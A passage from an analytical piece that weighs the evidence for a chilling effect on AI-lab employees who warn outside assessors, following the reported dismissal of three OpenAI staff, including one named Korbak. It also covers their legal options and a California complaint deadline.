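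The evidence of a chilling effect is limited so far. It comes mainly from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who are well placed to hear from frightened colleagues but have an obvious interest in the dispute. Their account is still believable, because Korbak's job required him to talk to the organisation that he says he lost his job over. Anyone who takes over that work has reason to write fewer messages and ask a lawyer about more of them. This fear is hard to measure from outside because outsiders can't see the warnings that employees decide not to send. The assessors could provide some evidence by publishing how many employees they asked to interview and how many agreed.

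None of the three appears to have filed a lawsuit or an official complaint that has become public. This is weak evidence about whether they have a case, because complaints can be confidential and an arbitration clause could keep a dispute out of open court. They have until about the beginning of October 2027 to complain to California's Labor Commissioner.
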